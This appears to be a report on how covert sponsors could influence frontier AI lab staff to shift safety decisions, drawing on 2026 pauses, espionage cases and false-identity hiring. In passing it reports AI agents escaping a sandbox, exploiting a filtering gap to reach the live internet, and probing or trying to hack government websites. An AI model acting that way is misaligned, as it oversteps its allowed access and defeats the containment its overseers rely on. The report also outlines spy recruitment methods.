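# Influence operations against AI lab staff to shift safety decisions

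## What such an operation is and which safety decisions it could reach

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what people believe or decide while hiding who is behind it or why. The best-known examples targeted voters. A narrower kind would target the staff of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, to change those companies' safety decisions. The sponsor might be a foreign state or a commercial rival. The operation would work through people, by influencing whom the lab hires, what its researchers believe, how they argue with one another, and who gives final approval.

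Safety decisions are a lab's choices about testing, safeguards, release, delay, disclosure and the resources that safety work receives. Two such decisions made news in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. There is no public evidence that a hidden party influenced either decision, but both illustrate how such decisions are made and how much they depend on the judgement of a few people.

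### Telling an influence operation from its neighbours

In this report, an activity is an influence operation on a lab if the sponsor hides its role from the lab, someone uses deception or coercion, and the target is a decision. Together, these conditions distinguish influence operations from similar activities. This is a working definition, not a legal one. The sponsor does not have to hide from everyone involved. An employee under blackmail may know exactly where the threat comes from, while the colleagues who hear her argue in a meeting do not. An agent of influence, meaning a person who advances a sponsor's aims from a trusted position, may not know that a sponsor exists.

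Espionage usually involves a hidden sponsor and deception, but its target is information. Copying model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, doesn't change the lab's decisions. Most official worry about frontier labs is about this kind of theft. Former officials who testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 talked about theft, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the committee that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, described Chinese efforts to embed spies and researchers in American firms. The same person could engage in both espionage and influence, since someone who joins a lab to copy files also sits in its meetings.

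Lobbyists want to influence decisions, but the people they lobby know whom they work for and can discount what they hear. The same is true of open advocacy, even when the advocate stands to gain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anyone can read Amodei's argument with that interest in mind.

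Amodei (2026) gives a less comfortable example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. So one lab is influencing its rivals' safety decisions through job candidates. This is still open influence, because the candidate gives a true reason and everybody can see which company benefits. If a hidden sponsor had paid the candidate to deliver the same message, it would be an influence operation, even if the wording were identical.

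That problem is most acute with ordinary disagreement. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its own researchers had voiced. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival labs, at a staff meeting. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects this shift with resignations and with public warnings from former researchers. Staff were pressing for a decision, in some cases very hard, but they did so openly and on their own behalf. A lab depends on such pressure to find its mistakes. Because the definition depends on who is behind an argument and the methods they use, nobody can apply it by judging whether the argument is good.

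### Frontier labs and their safety frameworks

*Frontier AI regulation* (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable ones that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", and warned that such capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A lab therefore cannot tell from its plans what a new model will be able to do. It has to test the model during or after training and interpret the results.

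A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI and other companies pledged at the AI Seoul Summit to publish such frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

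OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company's practices line up with legal requirements, which OpenAI says include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI still uses its older framework, partly for practices that go further than the law demands. These are presumably the practices that OpenAI could relax by its own decision, so persuading its leadership would be enough to change them.

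### The decisions and who makes them

Many other decisions depend on whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, cited preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, said that after further evaluations OpenAI believed Astra did meet it. A model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tests provide evidence of this ability, but they don't settle how many systems count as many, what counts as well protected, or when the evidence is enough. The people who design the tests and write up the results influence the conclusion well before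 an executive sees it.

The next decision is whether to release a model. At OpenAI, the leadership decides, based on the advisory group's recommendation about safeguards. The standard is loose. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the delayed GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Striking that balance requires judgement even if every measurement is sound. At Anthropic, the public account of such decisions has come from Amodei. In October he said that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). On November 30 he announced that it had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of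 advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The decision to pause training is the most dramatic of these, and the two cases from 2026 came about quite differently.

OpenAI's pause followed an incident on September 20, when an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service. The agent should have had only a stored copy of the web to search. OpenAI had been relying on a safety case, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. That argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, as the company conceded in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. To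 end the pause, it required proof that the gap was closed and additional red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The first condition is close to a question of fact, but the second requires someone to judge how much testing is enough. OpenAI also promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", in a statement quoted by Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, and that confidence is also a matter of judgment. The pause ended on October 1, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Training resumed under tighter security controls and without internet access for frontier models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Even the reason for the halt was somewhat unclear to outsiders.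 Condon's report for the Associated Press mentioned the halt alongside a disclosure, made hours earlier, about agents that had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, whereas the statement in the IANS report concerns the gap in the filtering.

No incident forced Anthropic's delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces the relevant passage of Amodei's second essay. Amodei writes that Anthropic moved pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January because it decided that its next generation of models would require a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) than it then had. The company chose that standard itself, so the delay depended almost entirely on its own judgement. Commenters on the forum recognised how little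 they could check. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle.

The law now governs some disclosures, but management keeps a good deal of discretion. In the September episode, OpenAI warned the federal agencies involved, although its agents did not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separately found that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed that finding at the time of Condon's report.

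Finally, an operation could try to influence how much staff and computing power safety work gets. Executives decide this through budgets and assignments, and it may be the decision that rules constrain least. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that development uses, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. With that much overhead, many employees will have honest reasons to want less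 monitoring. A gradual cut would also attract far less notice than a cancelled pause.

### Who might push, and in which direction

What follows about motives is inference from interests. It does not describe known plots.

A state whose labs trail the American ones has a reason to want the American labs slowed. Amodei estimates that US companies' lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-week delay amounts to roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. But Anthropic meant to use those weeks largely to improve the security around its model weights. A state hoping to catch up through its own research would therefore welcome the delay, while one hoping to steal the weights would want it called off, and a single government could hope to do both. A state might also have no particular decision in mind and want only to make the lab's researchers and executives too suspicious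 of one another to decide anything well.

Competitors have mixed interests too. By Amodei's account, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company benefits when a rival is delayed. A rival whose safety record looks bad may also lose customers and recruits. But a company that wants to release early would benefit if others did so first. Companies' public positions are also hard to interpret. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal for a slower industry. A common slowdown might preserve the leader's advantage or give the others time to catch up, and all three men may also have been sincere.

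An investor may want looser rules and faster releases, particularly in a company that, as Karpf reports, boasted of a $30 trillion potential market before its share sale. But the same investor might prefer the company to be cautious that quarter rather than risk a scandal in the month of the sale.

The direction of pressure on a lab is therefore poor evidence of who is behind it, and people openly push in both directions anyway. In September 2026 lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the labs to slow down, while President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He added, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Trump was inferring a motive from the direction of a demand. Applied generally, that inference would cast suspicion on legislators, safety researchers and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

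### The public record as of December 2026

The record contains espionage against technology companies, cases of impersonation, an arrest at OpenAI, and campaigns aimed at public opinion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces two of the public opinion campaigns to China, and both drew little engagement. The record contains no confirmed case of a covert sponsor changing a frontier lab's safety decision.

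It is hard to know how much weight to give that absence. Labs publish their decisions with brief reasons but seldom say who argued for what, so a decision shaped by a successful operation would look much like the ones described above. Perhaps nobody has tried, or nobody has succeeded. The open pressures on these companies in 2026 were strong, and none of the decisions described here needs a hidden sponsor to explain it. Any estimate of the danger has to rely on related evidence, including what is known about approaches to lab employees and the history of other institutions that states have tried to influence from inside.

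## Approaches to individual employees

In 2026 prosecutors, journalists and company security teams described a series of approaches to people who work in or around AI. Where the purpose is known, it was to get information. The approaches are still relevant to safety decisions, because anyone trying to change a lab's decisions from inside would have to find and win over employees in much the same way.

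### How a service recruits someone

Intelligence officers usually describe recruitment as a cycle. Randy Burkett set out the American version in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013, and the stages have slightly different names elsewhere.

The cycle starts with spotting, the search for people who have or could get access to what the service wants. Job advertisements are a cheap way to spot people. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications* (2026) described the websites, some in awkward English, of purported consulting firms looking for people who could gain government access. One firm, calling itself Davis Ryan Consulting, wanted a business analyst with the "ability to obtain a U.S. security clearance". Anyone who answers such an ad reveals their work history and some idea of what they want to do next.

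The next step is assessment, in which an officer, or someone working for one, tries to learn whether the person really has the access, what they want or fear, and whether they would report an odd conversation. This can feel like ordinary professional interest to the person being assessed.

Cultivating means building a relationship in which an improper request will eventually seem like a small step. Paid consulting suits this stage because the first commission can be harmless. *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports prosecutors' claim that fake consulting companies had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information. A friend can also cultivate a target, as Haakon Chevalier did when he sounded out the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer about passing information to the Soviet Union.

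Recruiting, in the narrow sense, is when the officer asks for secret cooperation. Some people are never asked directly, and others agree to help someone who has lied about which government or company he represents. The next stage is handling, in which the officer sets tasks, arranges safe communication, pays or praises the recruit, and eventually ends the relationship.

Real cases are often less orderly. Katherine Herbig's 2008 study for the US Defense Department, *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, found that two thirds of the Americans who had spied since 1990 volunteered, so no recruiter had to identify them first.

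The traditional list of motives is money, ideology, coercion and ego, which trainers shorten to MICE. Practitioners vary the list. Horace Frank, who used to oversee intelligence at the Los Angeles Police Department, listed "sex, money, ego and ambition" in Winton and Jarvie's *China's spy network in the Golden State*. Burkett thought MICE too simple because people rarely act from one motive, and he argued that it encourages officers to hunt for a weakness when they could be building a relationship. He proposed replacing it with the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion, which are that people return favours, defer to authority, want what is scarce, stay consistent with earlier commitments, agree with people they like, and follow what others around them do. Herbig's figures also count against including money on the list, since 80% of the spies she studied from after 1990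 received no payment.

Burkett's alternative to MICE fits influence operations better. His six principles also describe how colleagues in any research group persuade one another, so a recruiter who relied on them would leave little evidence that looked like bribery or blackmail.

The motives behind the one conviction so far for spying on AI technology may have been a mix of ambition, patriotism and the hope of profit. On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure for the benefit of China. He also applied to a Chinese talent programme, one of the state schemes that recruit scientists and engineers from abroad. In his application, he wrote that his own company's product would help China reach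 computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", according to the department's announcement of additional charges.

Candidates for talent programmes come forward themselves, so the sponsor does not have to find them. A report by the ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, cites a 2019 count of 600 recruits to China's Thousand Talents Program who worked for American companies. Joining such a programme is not espionage, and the count does not measure how many of them stole anything.

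### Recruiting to steal and recruiting to influence

An intelligence service that wants a lab's secrets and one that wants to change its decisions would do similar things until they ask an employee to cooperate, but after that they need different people.

A thief needs access but doesn't need colleagues' respect or invitations to meetings, so an obscure engineer with broad permissions may be ideal. The theft can take an afternoon, and it tends to leave traces, such as download logs, copied files, hidden hardware, or a payment soon after a delivery.

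An agent of influence at a frontier lab would need standing, which means being someone whose reading of a test result other people trust, or who is in the room when executives discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold. Such a person would not need unauthorized access to files. They could raise an objection, choose how to design an evaluation, or recommend a job candidate, and people in their position do those things every day for honest reasons. The evidence would therefore have to come from the agent's link to the sponsor, such as messages, meetings, or money. If the agent doesn't know there is a sponsor, that evidence may involve only the friend or consultant who talked to them.

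US law makes the same distinction. Stealing trade secrets is a crime whoever does it, but arguing in a meeting that a safeguard is unnecessary is not. To prosecute the speaker as a foreign agent, the government would have to show that he had agreed to act under a foreign state's direction or control.

Undetected influence operations may not be common, because theft gives an intelligence service quicker and more certain results. A service can count stolen pages, and its engineers can check whether they are useful. It has no comparable way to tell whether its agent changed a decision or the lab would have made the same one anyway, and the agent has reason to exaggerate. An agent also needs years to build standing, and in such a fast-changing industry, a researcher who was influential last year may have moved to another team or company. A service might still try influence if it already had someone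 well placed, or if a single decision mattered enough.

In a filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The filing also includes a warning about applicants with false identities. Pressure on staff could be used equally well for theft or for influence. The warnings are statements to investors about what might happen, and companies have legal reasons to make such statements broad.

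### The recorder at OpenAI

The best-documented case inside a frontier lab is that of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty.

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint against Alfozan. On or about September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted, and OpenAI worked out that it had been there for about two days. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorised to attend the meetings there. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

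Prosecutors accused an OpenAI employee of placing a recording device and charged him with one count of intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. They did not explain in the complaint what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, Tucker reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). OpenAI told Tucker that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, but that it had evidence he planned to put more devices around the building.

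Most of the argument since then has concerned Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a job on a planned AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal wrote in May. Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bail, and Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether it would do so even if bail were $10 million. On October 19, Tse ordered Alfozan to stay in jail as a flight risk.

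On November 24 the same judge, Tse, released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. "The government doesn't have that." Alfozan's lawyer had written that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which cites CNBC.

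The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one of them with representatives of a foreign government. They also found AI-generated transcriptions, which Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content. Prosecutors were due to argue the motion on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. As of early December, they had not charged him with acting for a foreign government.

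Even if a jury accepts all of the allegations, they fit several explanations. He could have been gathering material for a state, or on his own account to be more useful in a new job. The job offer proves little by itself, since governments and companies everywhere were trying to hire AI engineers in 2026, and it is not unusual for a royal to recruit a citizen for a national project. Consulates also help citizens in trouble abroad, though rarely with what the judge called "a blank check".

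Nobody has accused Alfozan of trying to change a decision, but the complaint says people in that conference room discussed OpenAI's strategic decisions, priorities and government engagements, as well as technical matters. A sponsor that regularly heard such meetings would learn who argues for delay, who wavers, and whose opinion settles the matter. It would need that knowledge to choose whom to recruit for influence, so the same recording could serve both information gathering and influence.

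### Strangers, honey traps and false names

A New York Times investigation published on December 2, 2026, found that spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The investigation drew on court documents and more than 20 interviews with company employees, security specialists and former investigators. It traced the threat to China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors.

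An engineer in Google's AI division said anonymously that a woman approached him earlier in the year at an Equinox gym in New York. She told him her home was a small California town near his, and later suggested lunch near the hotel where he was staying. Something "felt off", so he told Google's security team, which later informed him that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the paper.

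That confirmation supports the engineer's account but doesn't establish who the woman was. If Google's security team judged correctly, the detail about the town suggests that someone had studied him beforehand, so the spotting and some of the assessing were done before she spoke to him. The account ends with the invitation to lunch, and he never found out whether she wanted files, introductions or something that would take longer.

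A member of the same security team estimated that suspected honey-trap incidents, meaning approaches that use romance or sex, had nearly doubled over the past year. IANS gives no starting figure. Reports of this kind also go up when staff learn what to look for, and The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reported in October that companies including OpenAI had introduced counterintelligence training that covered honey traps. Both the approaches and the readiness to report them may have increased, and a single estimate can't separate the two.

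Older claims rest on even less evidence. TechSpot repeated a report in The Times of London that Chinese and Russian operatives were practising "sex warfare" on American technology workers, in some cases marrying their targets and having children with them. The report's named expert was James Mulvenon, chief intelligence officer of the private consultancy Pamir Consulting. Isackson (2026) argued in *How Hollywood, Langley and The New York Times Turned an AI Bubble* that business, intelligence agencies and the media deceive so habitually that ordinary readers can hardly separate fact from fiction in such stories. This is a fair warning about the estimates, but it goes too far for the Google case, where a named company's security team assessed a specific report.

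Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advised their staff in 2026 on how to avoid such approaches, according to the Times. The advice included keeping away from strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad.

This is sensible protection against a clumsy approach, though the last idea seems misguided, since an affair gives a blackmailer more hold over a married employee than over a single one. None of it would do much against the cultivation that influence requires. Researchers go to industry events to meet strangers, and the person best able to change a safety researcher's mind would probably appear as a respected peer with a good argument and a mutual friend.

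The most prominent case of the autumn involved the chipmaker Nvidia, which supplies most frontier labs but is not one itself. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in November having had an extramarital affair, Winton and Jarvie report. US officials believe the woman, an executive at a company called Megaspeed, is a Chinese intelligence asset. On November 5 the chairmen of three House committees called her a "publicly reported" asset, relying on press coverage rather than a finding of their own. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Huang told House committee leaders in writing on December 1 that he did not believe she was a spy, and he was due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

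The basic allegation is therefore disputed, but it has drawn attention to a possibility that training for junior staff overlooks. A chief executive's companion could try to influence his decisions, which are worth more than the information he can copy, and would not need his passwords to do so. However, IANS does not report that the woman asked Huang for anything or that any Nvidia decision changed because of her.

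Prosecutors have also charged a Russian with stalking employees of Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. Constantin lists the case among those that drew Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage. Stalking puts pressure on people, so it is closer to coercion than stealing files is. But the charge does not establish that a government sent the accused, or that the accused wanted the employees to do anything at work.

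The security company Proofpoint found that hackers aligned with China had posed as former US officials and as an Anthropic employee in messages to American AI policy experts. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials*, the hackers aimed to steal access to the experts' cloud accounts. They tried to win the experts' trust only long enough to get a login.

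This was espionage, and its targets worked outside the labs, but it does show that the attackers thought these experts would answer a message from a lab employee. An attacker who stole an expert's account could also read the expert's correspondence with people at the labs or write to them under the expert's name, though Proofpoint did not report anyone doing that.

### What the official counts measure

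Individual stories can't show how common approaches are. The closest figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at organisations cleared for classified government work. For fiscal 2025 it identified roughly 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, the number of suspicious-contact reports it received fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000.

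By those figures, the agency counted about 13 incidents for every 100 reports, up from about 8 the year before. Staff may have become better at recognising what was worth reporting, or the agency may have changed how it sorted the reports. Either way, incidents rose by only about 7%, far less than the near-doubling that the member of Google's security team estimated for honey traps.

The counts cover cleared defence contractors and universities, and AI labs only so far as they hold such clearances. They are counts of attempts to get information or technology, so the table might not include a foreign service that spent the year persuading a contractor's engineer to recommend weaker testing but never asked her for documents.

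Kyzer (2026), in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring*, argues that foreign adversaries exploit résumés, recruiting and professional relationships, and that federal agencies should recognise the risk without making it harder to hire the people they need. Her account covers relationships as well as break-ins, but it is still about the pursuit of sensitive information.

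Prosecutions are an even less reliable measure of how often employees are approached, because they depend on how hard the government looks. A joint strike force of the Justice and Commerce departments coordinated the Ding case and had charged 25 cases by the end of 2024. The law firm Steptoe expected such cases to remain a priority regardless of changes in the department's leadership. Six people told the Times that the Trump administration later disbanded the strike force, though a White House official pointed to other enforcement and counterintelligence measures. Prosecutions could therefore fall even if employees are approached as often as before.

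### The Saudi recruits at Twitter

An older case shows a complete recruitment inside a technology company, and it has been through the courts.

In 2014 Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East and North Africa. His job included dealing with prominent people in Saudi Arabia, so nobody needed a pretext to meet him. Early contacts included a request to verify a Saudi news personality's account, a routine favour for someone in his position. In December 2014 he met an official close to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, in London and received a luxury watch that he later valued at $42,000. He began looking up private details of accounts that criticised the Saudi government. Payments of $100,000 arrived in a Lebanese bank account opened in a relative's name.

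The second recruit, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer who maintained Twitter's systems. In 2015, after his own meeting with the official, he looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts, according to prosecutors. Twitter confronted him that December. He flew to Saudi Arabia almost at once and has never stood trial.

A San Francisco jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent and of several other offences. He received 42 months in prison and was ordered to forfeit $242,000. In December 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but sent the case back for resentencing. A year later the Supreme Court agreed to hear his argument that prosecutors had brought one charge, over a false invoice he gave the FBI, in the wrong district. That dispute does not affect the jury's finding that he worked for Saudi Arabia.

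Abouammo had some standing at Twitter. He knew the region's important users, and his colleagues would presumably have listened to him about which accounts to verify or which complaints to take seriously. A sponsor interested in Twitter's decisions could have used him to influence them. The Saudi official instead used him mainly to look up email addresses and telephone numbers, which suggests that intelligence services strongly prefer tangible results.

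### Which of the cases involved influence

Ding and the two Twitter employees took information, and the hackers Proofpoint described tried to. Alfozan is accused of recording it. The request to verify a Twitter account did seek a company decision, but the people asking were open about whom they represented, so it was closer to lobbying.

In the three remaining cases, the purpose is unknown or in dispute. The woman at the gym, if she was a spy, had not yet asked for anything. The Palantir charge involves pressure on staff, but no sponsor or demand has been established. The Nvidia allegation is unproven. If true, it would come closest to influence because it concerns someone close to a person who makes major decisions, though Nvidia does not decide when a frontier model is safe to release.

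There is no public case in which someone recruited a lab employee to change a safety decision. This may partly reflect where people have looked. The training, the official counts and the criminal charges all concern people who want information, and an employee befriended by someone who wanted to influence her opinions might have nothing to report except the friendship.

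## Hiring as a way into a lab

Most of the employees in those cases already had their jobs when someone approached them. A sponsor could also start earlier, by influencing who gets hired. An applicant might use a false identity, or might use their real one but already be working for someone else. The mix of people who apply, join and leave might also shift, with or without a sponsor's help, until the team's arguments change. There is plenty of evidence about false identities but very little about planted employees, and it is hard to say what evidence of a shifting mix would look like.

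### Applicants under false identities

The most direct statement from a frontier lab is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which began the paperwork for its stock-market listing on October 26. As Constantin quotes it, the company writes that it has been, and expects to continue being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Unlike the filing's warning about pressure on staff from states and competitors, this describes something that has already happened. Constantin does not report how many such applicants there were, who sent them, or whether any got a job.

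Screening applicants addresses only part of the risk, because an honest recruit can pass every check and come under pressure a year later.

The best-documented applicants with false identities are North Koreans who take remote computing jobs at American companies. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that their schemes have earned millions of dollars over the last eight years.

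The worker starts with a stolen or bought identity, usually a real American's, so a background check turns up a real person's clean record. AI now helps with the rest of the application. Anthropic (2025) found North Korean operatives using its Claude models to invent convincing professional backgrounds, complete coding tests, and do the actual work once Fortune 500 technology companies had hired them. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, often a "laptop farm" where an accomplice keeps many machines running, and the worker logs in from abroad.

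Video interviews have not reliably kept impostors from being hired. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer after four video interviews. The company had checked his documents, which belonged to someone else, and his face matched his photograph, which was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 became suspicious only when his new laptop began loading malicious software.

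In June 2025 the Justice Department announced actions in 16 states against North Korean IT worker schemes, and investigators seized 29 financial accounts, 21 fraudulent websites and about 200 computers. An indictment from that time described workers and accomplices who used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies, according to Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers fraudulently landed jobs at over 100 American firms*. Legal fees, network repairs and other damage cost those companies at least $3 million. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced five guilty pleas, including one from a Ukrainian who supplied identities.

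On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced further actions over North Korean remote work schemes that had affected more than 70 American companies. Otto (2026) reports in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* that prosecutors charged 14 people. In late September, agents had raided more than 40 homes in Texas and taken 187 laptops and other devices. The department did not tell Greig whether the raids and arrests were connected.

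Money is the main documented aim. Prosecutors say the group in the October case earned more than $3 million from about 70 companies, or roughly $43,000 per company. That is less than a year's pay for most programmers, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time. Later that month the US Treasury sanctioned a man who led a delegation of North Korean workers in Russia and made sure they met earnings targets (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). Some workers also steal. Cybersecurity Dive describes charges from 2025 over the theft of sensitive information and cryptocurrency, and the Treasury secretary accused North Korea's workers of using sensitive data to extort their employers. Theft and extortion are mostly further ways to make money, although stolen information could have other uses.

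Nothing in these cases suggests that a worker tried to change an employer's decisions, and the method would be poorly suited to that purpose. Safety researchers build a reputation through papers, former colleagues and a lot of time together in person, which would be hard to fake under someone else's name. A remote contractor who writes code for evaluations would need much less of a reputation, and the results of those evaluations feed into safety decisions. That position seems more exposed, but this is an inference from how labs work, and there is no known case of it being used this way.

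### Applicants who already serve a sponsor

An identity check won't catch an applicant who uses her own name and whose résumé is true. For example, nobody has accused Alfozan, the engineer charged with bugging OpenAI's conference room, of using a false name.

The best-known allegation that a state placed people inside a technology company concerns Twitter. Peiter Zatko ran the company's security until it dismissed him in January 2022. That July he filed a complaint with US authorities, and newspapers published it in August. He alleged that India's government had forced Twitter to hire specific people who were government agents, and that Twitter's weak internal controls would have given them access to large amounts of sensitive user data. He also said that executives believed this had happened and had not told users.

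Twitter replied that the complaint was a "false narrative" and "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies", and that it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership. After he testified to the Senate in September, the company added that its hiring was independent of any foreign influence. Zatko's supporting material on India went to the Justice Department and the Senate Intelligence Committee, so outsiders had little evidence for judging the claim. Since 2021, India had openly required large platforms to employ compliance officers who live in the country, but Zatko alleged that the government had gone further and chosen whom Twitter hired.

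Even if he was right, the case only partly resembles an influence operation on a lab. The sponsor would have coerced the company with some executives' knowledge and deceived users and ordinary colleagues, allegedly to get data. Still, an employee whom managers are afraid to dismiss is also awkward to overrule, and that could matter in an office that decides which posts to remove.

To force a company to hire someone, a government needs leverage, such as the power to block the company's service or arrest its local staff. Foreign governments have that power mainly over offices in their own countries, but OpenAI and Anthropic make their main safety decisions in San Francisco. To place someone near those decisions, a foreign state would more likely need a candidate the lab already wanted to hire. Such people are scarce and have many other offers, and the state would have to trust them for years.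 A lab could check candidates for ties to a foreign government, but these checks also flag honest people who have a state scholarship or a relative in public service.

### A slow change in who joins

The makeup of a team can also change without any planted employee. Suppose a safety team has 40 members, half of whom favour looser rules. Each year ten people leave, five from each side, and the lab replaces them. The balance stays the same only if half the recruits favour looser rules.

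Now suppose that share among recruits rises from 50% to 60%. After a year, the 30 people who stayed include 15 who favour looser rules, and the ten recruits include six. That makes 21 out of 40, or 52.5%. In every later year the team keeps three quarters of its old share and takes the remaining quarter from the recruits, so after *n* years the share is

60% − 10% × (3/4)ⁿ

which gives 54.4% after two years and about 55.8% after three. By then the looser side has gained a little over two people. It approaches 60% but never gets past it.

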